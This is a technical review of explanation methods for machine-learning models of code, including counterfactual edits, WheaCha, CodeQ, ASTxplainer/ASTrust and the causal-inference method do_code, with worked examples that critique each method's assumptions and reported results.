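In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) search for small changes that reverse a prediction, replacing tokens instead of deleting them. They study three BERT-type models at Facebook that predict whether a proposed code change will slow the software down, whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and whether it may spread untrusted data.

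In one example, a developer replaces the optimised call `genStoreHandle` with the general-purpose `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. If `genSimple` replaces `genHandle`, the model no longer predicts one, so the developer knows to look at the `genHandle` call first.

To find such edits, the algorithm hides one token at a time and uses a BERT-type masked language model to generate plausible replacements. It runs the classifier on each new version. If none reverses the prediction, it takes the most promising token and tries changing it together with each of the others, and so on. It renames an identifier everywhere at once, because engineers in a preliminary study found half-renamed code useless. They also found edits at opposite ends of a code change confusing, so the algorithm prioritizes edits that are close together.

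The masked language model is meant to keep the edited code natural. Replacing a returned object with the number 5 might also reverse the prediction, but only because the classifier was never trained on such code. Cito and colleagues also want the correct answer to change with the prediction, to exclude edits that merely cause the classifier to make a mistake. The algorithm cannot check this, so they rely on the classifier being accurate.

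That requirement suits a tool for fixing code, but it's poorly suited to finding out what a model uses. If renaming a variable reverses a prediction about speed, the edit isn't a counterfactual by Cito and colleagues' definition, yet it would reveal a serious flaw in the model. They do make some use of such cases, treating a nonsensical counterfactual as a hint that the prediction is wrong.

A replacement also removes one piece of code and adds another, and either change could reverse the prediction. Swapping `genHandle` for `genSimple` may reverse it because `genHandle` caused the original prediction, or because the model associates `genSimple` with fast code. Trying several replacements would help distinguish these explanations. If almost any other call reverses the prediction, `genHandle` is probably responsible.

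In a small evaluation, three engineers and researchers at Facebook looked at 30 predictions with their explanations. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged in 26 cases whether the model was right. The evaluation did not include judgements made without explanations for comparison, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

For the model that looks for untrusted data, Cito and colleagues compared explanations with reasons that experts had written. They sampled 30 code changes but found an explanation of at most five tokens for only 11. Two members of the team judged that in 10 of these, at least one of the top five explanations shared at least half of its tokens with the expert's reason. A method that deletes tokens did worse and found no explanation in four of the 11 cases.

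The 10 out of 11 result is a generous measure of plausibility, since the algorithm found up to 124 explanations for a single change and only one of the top five had to match. The 19 changes without a short explanation seem at least as important. Redundant cues may account for some of them. Changing either sorting cue alone has no effect, so a search that builds on its most promising edit has no basis for starting with either one.

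Large language models can now write such edits, including edits meant to explain their own answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds these self-explanations unreliable. It recommends testing each edit in a new conversation, because the model's earlier answer could influence the result. *VISION* (2025), which uses a language model's edits to train vulnerability detectors, warns that some of those edits may be unrealistic.

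### Requiring both at once

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) argue in *WheaCha* that a fragment is the reason for a prediction only if it produces the prediction on its own and deleting it changes the prediction. In their example, the model seq-GNN predicts the name `addItem` for a method. The statement `log("Add item;")` is enough for this prediction on its own, so SIVAND could return it, but deleting it from the full method barely changes the model's probabilities. The call `mItems.add()` passes both tests, because the model predicts `addItem` from the call alone and `retQueue` when the call is deleted.

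WheaCha looks for the shortest part of a program that preserves the prediction alone and changes it when removed. Wang and colleagues call this part the wheat and the rest the chaff. The search has two stages:

- **Reduce** tries every single statement, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, until at least one combination passes both tests.
- **Mutate** then trims the surviving statements. It tries to delete each element and, if that fails, to replace it with a name the model has never seen. If `foo.bar` still works as `foo.` plus an unknown name, the model needed a field access there but not that particular field.

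Delta debugging can stop before it finds the smallest piece of code that preserves the prediction. In the same method, it stopped at `size();`, `return;` and `mItems.add(position);` because removing any one piece changed the prediction, even though `mItems.add()` alone would have preserved it.

Wang and colleagues applied WheaCha to four models: code2vec and seq-GNN, which predict method names; GGNN, which detects misused variables; and CodeBERT, which they used to write documentation. The search averaged under 20 seconds per program. Reduce never needed more than three statements in over a million programs. The final fragments averaged 6 to 10 tokens, versus 10 to 17 for delta debugging. An exhaustive search found nothing shorter for 79,208 fragments, mostly from small programs, but the breakdown of these cases omits GGNN and CodeBERT.

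Passing both tests rules out fragments like the log statement, but it also loses information, as the sorting cues illustrate:

| Search | Either cue is enough | Both cues are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest part that preserves the prediction | One cue | Both cues |
| Smallest part whose removal changes it | Both cues | One cue |
| WheaCha | Both cues | Both cues |

WheaCha gives the same answer in both columns, just as Shapley values do. Reporting the first two searches separately would tell the cases apart.

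The fragments are unlike normal programs, so the models may not react to them as they would to normal code. To test this, Wang and colleagues added hundreds of thousands of similar fragments to the training data and retrained the models. They first recruited 542 students and developers to check the labels. After retraining, WheaCha returned the same fragment as before in 93–97% of programs, while SIVAND did so in only 38–46%.

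They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort SIVAND's explanations but not WheaCha's. Alternatively, a program may contain several sufficient fragments, and a slight change in the model can lead SIVAND to a different one. The retraining may also have favoured WheaCha, because the approved fragments kept their original labels, which trained the models to make the same prediction from a fragment as from a whole program.

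Wang and colleagues also tested whether the wheat received high attribution scores. The 10% of tokens ranked highest by attention contained all of the wheat in 38–53% of programs, compared with only 2–8% for integrated gradients and 4–6% for SHAP. The comparison assumes that WheaCha's definition of wheat is correct, so it does not show that attention is the most faithful method. It is also very strict, since a single low-scoring bracket counts as failure. Even the top 90% of tokens by integrated gradients contained all the wheat in only 23–30% of programs, whereas the top 90% of a random ranking would contain all of a seven-token fragment about 48% of the time.

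In the version presented at SPLASH (2023), a programming conference, they report that WheaCha also helped people to identify faulty models.

Much of the wheat consists of names. In 49–78% of programs, depending on the model and dataset, every statement in the wheat was a bare identifier. For one bubble-sort method, the wheat was the variable name `swapped`, which was enough for the model to predict `sort`. This example does not show how the model would name a sorting method without that variable, or whether it would call any method with a variable named `swapped` a sort. Finding out requires making the same edit in many programs.

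## Adding up single explanations into a summary of a corpus

Another way to describe a model's general behavior is to explain thousands of predictions separately and combine the results. CodeQ collects the input tokens that are enough to preserve each prediction, while ASTxplainer and its successor ASTrust average the probabilities that a model assigns to different kinds of syntax. Both approaches produce charts of loops, operators and exceptions, but only CodeQ's charts show which parts of the input the predictions are based on.

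### How CodeQ works

CodeQ is the method behind the rationales that Khati and colleagues compared with developers' answers. Palacio, Khati and colleagues (2025), in *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations*, set out an earlier version. For each token wₜ that the model generates, they want the smallest set r of earlier tokens from which the model would still rank wₜ first:

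r(wₜ) = argmin |r| such that argmax_w P(w | r) = wₜ

Trying every subset would take far too long, so CodeQ uses a greedy search. SIVAND starts with the whole program and deletes tokens, whereas CodeQ starts with nothing and adds them. It runs the model on each earlier token alone and keeps the one that gives wₜ the highest probability. It then tries adding each of the remaining tokens, keeps the best, and continues until wₜ is the top prediction:

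r⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {argmax_j P(wₜ | r⁽ᵏ⁾ ∪ {j})}

Suppose the model has written `else`, and the earlier tokens include a line break, `if` and `return`. The probability of `else` is 0.10 given only the line break, 0.08 given only `if`, and 0.03 given only `return`, so the search keeps the line break. Adding `if` raises the probability to 0.20, and adding `return` as well raises it to 0.65, which makes `else` the top prediction. The rationale has three tokens, but `if` and `return` might have been enough without the line break. The search doesn't test this, so a summary that counts line breaks in rationales may include many that weren't needed for the predictions.

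The search is also slow. Choosing ten tokens from a prompt of 100 takes 955 runs of the model, and the result explains only one generated token.

A model trained on complete code may behave erratically when it receives only three scattered tokens. To prevent this, Palacio, Khati and colleagues first fine-tune the model with word dropout, which hides tokens at random during training so that the model learns to predict from partial text. They used codeparrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters, and fine-tuned it for 60,000 steps on its original dataset of about five million Python samples, with a dropout rate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.00001. This step requires access to the model's weights, which rules out closed models.

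The rationales for one snippet fill a table φ, with scores for each pair of input token and generated token. CodeQ then replaces the tokens with their syntax categories, or with parts of speech such as nouns for words in comments and names. If `if` was in the rationale for `else`, for example, its score counts towards the influence of conditionals on conditionals. The new table no longer records where the tokens stood in the program. Finally, CodeQ combines the tables of all n snippets:

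Φ[c, c′] = g(φ₁[c, c′], …, φₙ[c, c′])

Here φₛ[c, c′] is the score for category c influencing category c′ in snippet s, and g is a summary such as the mean, median or maximum.

Palacio, Khati and colleagues describe each score as an estimated probability for a pair of tokens. The greedy search computes the probability of the target after a token is added to the rationale. If the score is this probability, it depends on the order in which tokens are selected. In the example, `return` would score 0.65 and `if` 0.20, although `return` on its own was the weakest of the three tokens.

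### Results for completion and test generation

The four sets of 100 prompts, with 30 samples of each prompt, gave codeparrot-small different kinds of information. Prompts in the first set contained a method's signature and part of its body, and the second set added an English description. The third set had only the description and signature, and the fourth had only the description.

Parser errors, expressions, indentation, punctuation and structural tokens were among the most frequent categories in the rationales. Exceptions, pronouns and conjunctions were among the rarest. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies on "shallow syntactic heuristics" and uses loops and conditionals much less than a developer would.

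They also conclude that the model shifts from syntactic patterns towards meaning as the prompt contains less code and more English. The following rows from their results show the mean scores for one category's influence on another.

| Influence | Signature and partial body | Description, signature and partial body | Description and signature | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions on assertions | 0.410 | 0.327 | 0.264 | 0.297 |
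| Exceptions on punctuation | 0.647 | 0.143 | 0.223 | 0.196 |
| Assertions on exceptions | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.490 |
| Nouns on object-oriented elements | 0.138 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.185 |
| Nouns on `return` | 0.113 | 0.138 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| Punctuation on `return` | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.123 | 0.161 |

Khati and colleagues cite the link between assertions and exceptions in the last column, and the greater influence of nouns on object-oriented elements, as signs of higher-level reasoning. But the changes do not show a clear shift from syntax to meaning. Adding an English description to the prompt sharply reduced the influence of nouns on these elements, and their influence rose only when the description stood alone. In the description-only prompts, punctuation also became more influential, and its influence on `return` grew more than the influence of nouns did.

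Some of the large values may also come from very few cases. Exceptions were rare in the rationales, and each column is based on only 100 distinct prompts. Palacio, Khati and colleagues used bootstrapping, which draws repeatedly from the existing data, to obtain at least 100 values per category. But if a category has three observed values, resampling them 100 times still gives information about only three cases. The table would be easier to interpret if it included the number of prompts behind each cell.

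Khati and colleagues also applied CodeQ to BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model that wrote unit tests for 1,000 Java samples. The method under test had the largest average influence, at 0.5, followed by method signatures at 0.22 and the class at 0.14, which is what one would hope for from a test generator. But the average output shrank from 83 tokens in the first trial to about 47 in the 30th. Independent samples for the same inputs should not become steadily shorter, so it is doubtful whether these trials were true repeats.

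### Averages of the model's confidence

ASTxplainer, the method in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*, runs a model on existing code, records the next-token probabilities, and matches each token to a node of the syntax tree. It does not search for influential input. A node's score combines the probabilities of the tokens below it, and a category's score combines the scores of its nodes across the corpus. *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) presents much the same method under the name ASTrust.

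Both papers use the example of the parameter list `(string, character)`. The opening bracket has a probability of 0.07, the two names 0.4 and 0.1, the comma 0.5 and the closing bracket 0.1. The score for the whole list is 0.23, the mean of these five probabilities. However, both papers state that they used the median in their studies, which would be 0.1 here. The model therefore appears more than twice as confident in the same code when the score is the mean.

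The ASTxplainer study compared 12 open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. It used Python methods from commits made in 2022, after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Overall scores ranged from 0.48 for GPT-Neo 125M, trained mostly on English, to 0.84 for a CodeGen model with two billion parameters and extra training on Python.

| Category | GPT-Neo 125M | CodeGen 2B |
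|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Data types | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Iteration | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural language | 0.32 | 0.73 |

Iteration had the smallest gap. The study suggests that GPT-Neo did well on it because `for` and `while` are also common English words. An overall accuracy score would not reveal such differences between categories, and a developer could use them to decide which parts of a completion to check first.

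That use depends on calibration, meaning that tokens given a probability of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues state this condition and cite evidence that code-completion models tend to meet it. But they also treat confidence as "a proxy" for the model's reasoning, which calibration does not justify. A model could give `else` a probability of 0.95 because of an earlier `if` or because of the indentation, and ASTrust would produce the same score in both cases. The 0.94 for scope may also be due in large part to the closing brackets in this category, which the grammar often requires.

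In Pearl's terms, these averages are associations, whereas CodeQ runs the model on altered input. *Protocode* shows that the averaging step doesn't depend on the kind of score. It keeps ASTrust's procedure, with eight categories instead of ten, but replaces the probabilities with attribution scores based on prototypes, or representative examples. Such averages can only be as informative about influence as the scores that go into them.

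ASTxplainer and ASTrust also claim that the category scores causally affect the model's cross-entropy. The ASTxplainer study estimates these effects after adjusting for the code's length and complexity and the size and depth of its syntax tree. Identifiers have the largest effect of any single syntax element, at −1.78 for GPT-Neo and −2.89 for CodeGen, compared with −0.10 and −0.01 for `for` statements. The negative sign means that higher confidence in identifiers goes with lower cross-entropy.

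This relationship is largely true by definition, because cross-entropy is calculated from the same probabilities. In the earlier snippet `return count;`, raising the probability of `count` from 1/16 to 1/2 halves the snippet's cross-entropy, whatever caused the rise. The effect is large for identifiers mainly because code contains many of them and they are hard to predict. Adjusting for confounders cannot make this relationship explain the model's errors.

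### Why the fall in entropy proves little

Khati and colleagues argue that categories make rationales clearer, and they support this with entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The reported entropy was 18.18 to 20.89 bits for tokens and about half that, 9.74 to 9.98 bits, for categories.

Any grouping of the tokens would lower the entropy. Eight equally common tokens have an entropy of 3 bits. Putting four in a category for loops and four in one for operators reduces it to 1 bit, but so does sorting the tokens alphabetically and splitting the list in the middle. The entropy of the tokens equals the entropy of the categories plus the average entropy within each category. That average cannot be negative, so grouping can never increase entropy. Putting every token in the same category would reduce the entropy to zero, but the reader would learn nothing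 from it.

A fairer test would compare the syntax categories with many random groupings of the same sizes. If the random groupings had about the same entropy, the fall in entropy would come just from having fewer labels. Even a clear difference would only show that the syntax categories put common tokens together. A more useful test would check whether tokens in the same category behave alike, for example whether the effect of deleting `for` helps predict the effect of deleting `while`.

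The reported entropies are also too high for the distribution they supposedly describe. Khati and colleagues refer to the pooled frequencies of categories, but the entropy of a distribution over about 30 categories is at most log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. They may have pooled pairs of input and output categories instead. Thirty categories give 900 pairs and a maximum of 9.8 bits, and 32 categories would raise the maximum to 10 bits. But the entropy only gets close to these limits if nearly all pairs are about equally common, and the category counts are far too uneven for that.

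The list may instead have pooled the 30 trials, with a separate entry for each category in each trial. It would then also have about 900 entries, and its entropy could be close to 9.8 bits if the entries were probability scores of similar size, but not if they were frequencies. The token figures are just as puzzling, because 20.89 bits requires at least 1.9 million different outcomes, and a model of this kind usually has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. The token pool may have contained pairs of tokens or a separate entry for every token occurrence. If so, the halving may only mean that one list had around a thousand entries and the other had hundreds of thousands or more.

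Khati and colleagues also report that grouping makes the signal about six times stronger, because the median score rises from below 0.012 for tokens to about 0.07 for categories. Averaging can raise the median without adding any information. Suppose each of three categories contains three tokens with scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.19. The median of the nine token scores is 0.01, but every category has a mean of 0.07, so the median across categories is also 0.07. Whether averaging explains the reported rise depends on how CodeQ combined the scores, but a comparison with random groupings would again show whether it does.

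### Common tokens and influential tokens

The conclusion that codeparrot-small prefers shallow syntax rests on how often each category appears in rationales. A category that is common in the prompts would appear often even if the search picked tokens at random. Suppose the prompts contain 300 punctuation marks and 20 loop keywords, and the rationales include 60 punctuation marks and 12 loop keywords. Punctuation appears five times as often in the rationales, but the search selected 20% of the punctuation marks and 60% of the loop keywords. Comparing categories therefore requires dividing each count by the number of tokens in that category that the search could have chosen.

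Ranking the categories by median probability changes the order. The median is 0.187 for exceptions, 0.092 for loops and 0.064 for structural tokens. Palacio, Khati and colleagues noticed the same tendency in the earlier version, where the most frequent categories had lower probabilities than the rarest ones. A claim about what the model prefers should hold under both rankings. The medians do not establish that the model prefers meaningful tokens, because the scores may depend on the order of selection and the medians of rare categories are less certain.

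The results for test generation contain the same conflict. The fields of the Java class had an average influence of 0.006, the lowest of any input part Khati and colleagues list. Yet they describe fields as having the highest impact, because about 11,000 tokens were involved.

The published counts are also inconsistent. In the text, Khati and colleagues rank structural tokens first by a large margin, with about 1.19 million occurrences. Their table lists only 69,100, fewer than for expressions (117,000) or parser errors (180,000).

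It is also debatable whether the largest categories are shallow. The parser treats English descriptions as errors, and three of the four prompt sets contain them, so some of the "errors" in the rationales may be words that specified what the model should write. Palacio, Khati and colleagues repeated the analysis with the descriptions labelled as natural language and report that the distribution hardly changed, so this is less of a concern for the overall pattern. They also count expressions as meaningless, but the condition `count > limit` in an `if` statement is an expression, and a developer would consider it the most important part of the statement.

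Redundant cues create a bias that a larger corpus does not remove. In the sorting example, suppose the docstring alone gives `sorted` a probability of 0.91 and the function's name alone gives it 0.90. Either cue is enough to make `sorted` the top prediction, so the greedy search picks the docstring, which gives the higher probability, and stops. If this happens in 10,000 files, the summary will count the docstring in 10,000 rationales and the name in none, even though the two cues are almost equally strong.

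### Opposite effects that disappear in an average

Suppose comments raise the probability of the correct next token by 0.4 in half the files of a corpus, where they describe the code accurately, and lower it by 0.4 in the other half, where they are out of date. As in the earlier example of a condition's effect on `else`, the average effect is zero, the same as for a model that ignores comments. The average absolute effect is 0.4. A company that deleted all comments because the average effect is zero would make predictions worse in the files with accurate comments, while one that kept them all would leave predictions worse than necessary in the files with outdated comments.

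Averages of confidence have the same weakness. A category scores 0.5 if the model gives its tokens a probability of 0.5 everywhere, and also if it gives them 0.9 in half the files and 0.1 in the rest. The ASTxplainer study reports the range of the scores, which is about 0.2 to 0.9 for models trained on natural language but only 0.7 to 1.0 for the best CodeGen model. The range indicates which averages hide large differences, but not which files are responsible. To find that out, a researcher has to split the corpus by a property such as whether the comments are up to date.

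CodeQ's scores are probabilities, so positive and negative values cannot cancel. But the search looks only for tokens that support what the model wrote. If an outdated comment led the model to write a wrong token, the comment would count as support for that token. The summary would then show that comments were influential in both halves of the corpus, but not that they helped in one half and misled the model in the other. A token that made the model's choice less likely would usually not appear in the summary.

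The scores also vary widely within categories. Most categories in the earlier version had a mean of around 0.06, with standard deviations of up to 0.13. When the standard deviation can be twice the mean, a single number per category poorly describes individual programs.

### Which model the summary describes

The fine-tuned version of codeparrot-small generated the code in these experiments, and CodeQ searched for rationales in that version. The results therefore describe a model that nobody uses for programming. They apply to the released model only if fine-tuning did not change which parts of the input the model uses.

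Word dropout can change which tokens a model relies on. A model that always sees a docstring and a matching function name can rely on the docstring alone, but if training often hides the docstring, the model has to learn to use the name as well. Indentation and punctuation are so common that some will survive almost any dropout, so the fine-tuning may have increased the model's use of shallow cues.

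Explanations may change when a model is retrained. Most of SIVAND's fragments changed when Wang and colleagues retrained their models. CodeQ's rationales may change too because, like SIVAND's fragments, they only have to be enough to preserve a prediction.

Leaving out the fine-tuning would not solve the problem, because the search would then depend on how the released model reacts to a few disconnected tokens. It would be better to compare the released and fine-tuned versions on nearly complete programs. ASTxplainer could provide a first comparison, since it gave the released codeparrot-small scores of 0.61 overall, 0.68 for exceptions and 0.63 for iteration. But similar scores for the fine-tuned version would only show that the two are about equally confident. To find out whether they use the same parts of the input, a researcher could delete one token at a time from full prompts and compare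 how much each version's predictions change.

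## How do_code estimates causal effects from collections of code

Palacio and colleagues designed do_code (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2024) to estimate how much a property of the code, such as its bugs or comments, changes a model's predictions. Summaries of rationales or confidence scores do not measure this. The method compares collections of real code that differ in the property, which avoids a drawback of the deletion methods, which run the model on fragments nobody would write. Collections of real code usually differ in other ways too, so do_code includes adjustments meant to correct for those differences.

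do_code has four steps: draw a causal graph, use the graph to decide what to calculate, calculate it, and test the result. These follow the steps of the open-source library described in *DoWhy* (2020), which Palacio and colleagues use for the calculations.

### Drawing the causal graph

The graph needs a treatment, the property whose effect the researcher wants to know, and an outcome, the measure the treatment may affect. For example, the treatment could be whether a function contains a bug, and the outcome could be the model's cross-entropy on that function. Palacio and colleagues also use the average next-token probability for a syntax category, such as loops, as an outcome, which gives a separate estimate for each category.

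The length of the function may be a confounder, since longer functions tend to have both more bugs and a higher total cross-entropy. If Z is length, T is the bug and Y is cross-entropy, the graph has the arrows Z → T, Z → Y and T → Y. Each variable also has an equation:

Z = f_Z(U_Z)

T = f_T(Z, U_T)

Y = f_Y(T, Z, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the researcher has not modelled, such as the programmer's experience.

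do_code does not discover these arrows in the data. The researcher has to supply them from knowledge of programming. Palacio and colleagues start with 16 possible confounders, including the number of lines, loops, comparisons, string literals and variables in a function.

### Adjusting for length

Suppose a model's cross-entropy averages 3.0 on long functions and 2.0 on short ones, whether or not they contain a bug. A researcher has equal numbers of buggy and fixed functions, but 80% of the buggy ones are long, compared with 20% of the fixed ones. The observed means are:

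buggy: 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 2.8

fixed: 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.2

The gap of 0.6 looks like an effect of bugs, but it is entirely due to length.

Ordinary conditioning produces this gap because it describes the functions that happen to have each value of the treatment:

p(y | t) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z | t)

The adjustment formula describes what would happen if somebody set the treatment to t for every function:

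p(y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z)

The formulas differ only in the last factor. Setting the treatment removes the arrow from length to bugs, so the adjusted formula uses the mix of lengths in the whole collection, p(z), instead of the mix in one group, p(z | t). Half of all functions are long, so both adjusted means are 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.5, and the estimated effect is 0.

Now suppose that a bug really does add 0.1 to cross-entropy. Buggy functions then average 3.1 if they are long and 2.1 if they are short, and adjustment recovers the true effect:

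| | Observed: buggy, fixed | Observed gap | Adjusted: buggy, fixed | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs have no effect | 2.8, 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| Bugs add 0.1 | 2.9, 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.6, 2.5 | 0.1 |

The adjusted gap is the average treatment effect, the mean difference in the outcome between giving everyone the treatment and giving it to no one:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

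The effect has the same units as the outcome. Palacio and colleagues code fixed functions as 1 and buggy ones as 0, so they would report the effect in the second row as −0.1, which means that fixing the bugs lowers cross-entropy.

The back-door criterion determines whether a set of variables is enough for this adjustment. The set must block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, and it must not contain anything the treatment causes. In the example, the only such path is bug ← length → cross-entropy, and adjusting for length blocks it.

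### Confounder or mediator

Length could instead be a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Suppose each bug was a block of code that someone pasted in twice, and programmers fixed it by deleting the copy. The arrow then runs from the bug to length. Fixing the bugs would lower the average cross-entropy from 2.8 to 2.2, so the effect is 0.6, and adjusting for length would remove all of it from the estimate.

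The data are the same in both cases. Whether the answer is 0 or 0.6 depends on the direction of one arrow, which the researcher has to know from how the bugs and fixes came about. (A researcher might still want to know whether bugs matter apart from their effect on length, but that is a different question from what would happen if someone fixed them.)

This is a problem for the bug data that Palacio and colleagues use, because it pairs buggy functions with their fixed versions. Within a pair, a difference in length results from the fix and cannot have caused the bug. The same applies to other variables on their list. For example, a fix that inserts `if (user != null)` adds a comparison, so adjusting for the number of comparisons could remove part of the fix's effect. Comments raise the same problem, because deleting them shortens the function.

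Pairs also allow a simpler analysis, in which the researcher subtracts the cross-entropy of each fixed function from that of its buggy version and averages the differences. This cancels the influence of everything the two versions share, measured or not, such as the project and the original author's habits. The result is the total effect of the fixes, including any effect through length.

### Using an instrument

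If a researcher cannot measure an important confounder, they may still be able to estimate the effect using an instrument. An instrument is a variable that influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome.

Suppose that a company wants to know how comments affect a model's predictions. More careful programmers may write more comments and also write more predictable code, and the company has no measure of carefulness. It picks half of its repositories at random and asks programmers there to comment their functions. As a result, 70% of the functions in those repositories have comments, compared with 30% elsewhere, and the average cross-entropy is 2.46 instead of 2.50. If comments have the same effect in every function, that effect is

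(2.46 − 2.50) / (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.1

The random choice is unrelated to how careful the programmers are. But the estimate would still be wrong if the request also led them to choose clearer variable names, because the calculation attributes the whole difference to comments.

Palacio and colleagues compared functions that do the same job but differ in their text, and tried the number of tokens as an instrument. The treatment was the number of edits needed to turn one function into the other, and the outcome was the difference in cross-entropy between them. The number of tokens seems a poor instrument because it can affect the outcome directly, since longer functions have more tokens that can contribute to the difference, whatever the number of edits. In their discussion, they describe the causal graphs for this comparison as not robust in refutation tests, although the test results they publish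 are almost identical to the original estimates.

### Estimating the effect

If length were the only confounder, a researcher could compare long functions with long ones and short functions with short ones. This becomes impractical with 16 confounders. Even if each were recorded only as high or low, there would be 65,536 combinations, more than the 64,722 functions in the bug dataset.

do_code therefore uses propensity scores when the treatment has two values. A function's propensity score is the probability that it belongs to the treated group, given its confounders. If the treatment is having a bug, the score in the length example is 0.8 for a long function and 0.2 for a short one. Propensity score matching pairs each function with one from the other group that has a similar score, and averages the differences in outcome. Here it would pair long functions with long ones, and the average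 difference would be 0.

Another way to use the scores is to weight the functions, which follows from rewriting the adjustment formula:

p(y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(t, y, z) / p(t | z)

Suppose there are 100 buggy functions. Each of the 80 long ones has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the 20 short ones has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weights in each group add up to 100, so the weighted mean is 2.5, as before.

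Neither approach works if some kinds of function occur in only one group. If every long function had a bug, there would be no fixed long functions to compare them with.

For numerical treatments, such as the number of layers in the model, do_code uses linear regression:

Y = a + bT + cZ

The coefficient b is the estimated effect of one more layer on functions of the same length. The equation assumes that each added layer has the same effect, so going from 6 layers to 7 would change the outcome as much as going from 23 to 24.

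All of these estimates also require an assumption called ignorability:

(Y⁰, Y¹) ⊥ T | Z

Y⁰ and Y¹ are the outcomes that a function would have under each value of the treatment, T. Among functions with the same values of the measured confounders, Z, these outcomes must be unrelated to the treatment the function actually had. Palacio and colleagues describe this assumption correctly in words, but their formula swaps T and Z. The assumption fails if Z omits an important confounder. DoWhy displays the warning "there might always be missing confounders" when it analyses data from outside a randomised experiment.

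### What the refutation tests can detect

do_code then applies four refutation tests, each of which changes the data and repeats the estimate.

| Test | Change to the data | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random common cause | Add a random variable to the list of confounders | The estimate stays the same |
| Unobserved common cause | Simulate a confounder related to both treatment and outcome | The estimate changes only a little |
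| Placebo treatment | Replace the treatment with a random variable | The estimate falls to about 0 |
| Data subset | Use a random part of the data | The estimate stays about the same |

If an estimate fails a test by changing a lot when the researcher leaves out a random fifth of the functions, it may depend on a few unusual functions or be based on too little data.

Passing is much weaker evidence, because an estimate can be stable and still be wrong. If the researcher in the length example never recorded length, they would report an effect of 0.6 although bugs have no effect, and this estimate would pass all three tests without any sign that length is missing. Adding a random variable leaves the estimate at about 0.6. So does taking a random 80% of the functions, because the buggy ones are still mostly long. In the placebo test, the researcher labels functions "buggy" or "fixed" at random,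 so about half of each group is long, both means are about 2.5, and the placebo effect is about 0, as it should be.

The test with a simulated confounder addresses this problem more directly, but its result depends on how strong the researcher makes the confounder. DoWhy's *4. Refute the obtained estimate* advises only that the estimate "should not be too sensitive", which leaves the threshold to the researcher. The library can also choose the strength automatically, but it then assumes that no hidden confounder is stronger than the observed ones, according to *Simulation-based sensitivity analysis* in PyWhy's official guide to the library. If the researcher had recorded only weak confounders, the test would simulate another weak one and greatly understate the effect of length.

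A more useful question is how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for the whole estimate. In the example, being long adds 1.0 to a function's cross-entropy and is 60 percentage points more common among buggy functions, producing a gap of 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6. An estimate of 0.1 could come from a hidden property that adds 0.5 and is 20 points more common in one group. A researcher who knows the code can judge whether such a property is likely. PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package* lists the library's more formal versions of this analysis alongside the simulation.

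Researchers sometimes overstate what the tests can establish. *DoWhy* describes the placebo test as an attempt to refute the full analysis, including the graph, and Palacio and colleagues write that refutation methods inform researchers about the graph's validity. The length example contradicts both claims, because the placebo effect is 0 even though the graph lacks its most important variable. Mendez is more careful in *A Beginner’s Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy*, noting that passing the tests cannot replace the assumptions behind an estimate. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026), which uses the same library, also treats a pass as a reason for more confidence but not as proof of causality.

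The placebo test is least informative when the original estimate is close to 0, because a random treatment should also give an estimate near 0. If a researcher wrongly adjusted for a mediator and so reduced a true effect of 0.6 to 0, the estimate would still pass the test.

### Checking the graph against the data

Palacio and colleagues also check whether their proposed confounders are related to both treatment and outcome. In the bug dataset, the correlation between the number of tokens and cross-entropy is 0.87 for a recurrent network and 0.88 for a small GPT-2 model, but only 0.36 for a third model. The number of tokens hardly differs between buggy and fixed functions, however. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap, is 0.06.

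Length is a confounder only if it is related to both bugs and cross-entropy. If 52% of the buggy functions and 48% of the fixed ones were long, instead of 80% and 20%, the false effect in the length example would shrink from 0.6 to 0.04. Adjusting for length can therefore make little difference when the two groups have nearly the same mix of lengths. These correlations cannot show whether length is a confounder or a mediator, because it would be related to both bugs and cross-entropy in either case.

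Palacio and colleagues also report that all their graphs passed a check of whether the graph could have produced the data. They describe this check as part of the identification step, in which the researcher uses the graph to find a formula for the effect. But that step needs no data, as the DoWhy documentation explains, so completing it cannot show that the graph fits. Data on length, bugs and cross-entropy alone also cannot refute the basic graph of these variables, because it has an arrow between every pair and so is compatible with any pattern of correlations among them.

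### An average for a particular collection

Palacio and colleagues call do_code a post hoc global method, post hoc because it studies a model after training and global because it reports only the average effect across functions. Its explanations follow a template that states how much worse the model did on loops when it moved from fixed to buggy code, and gives the average treatment effect.

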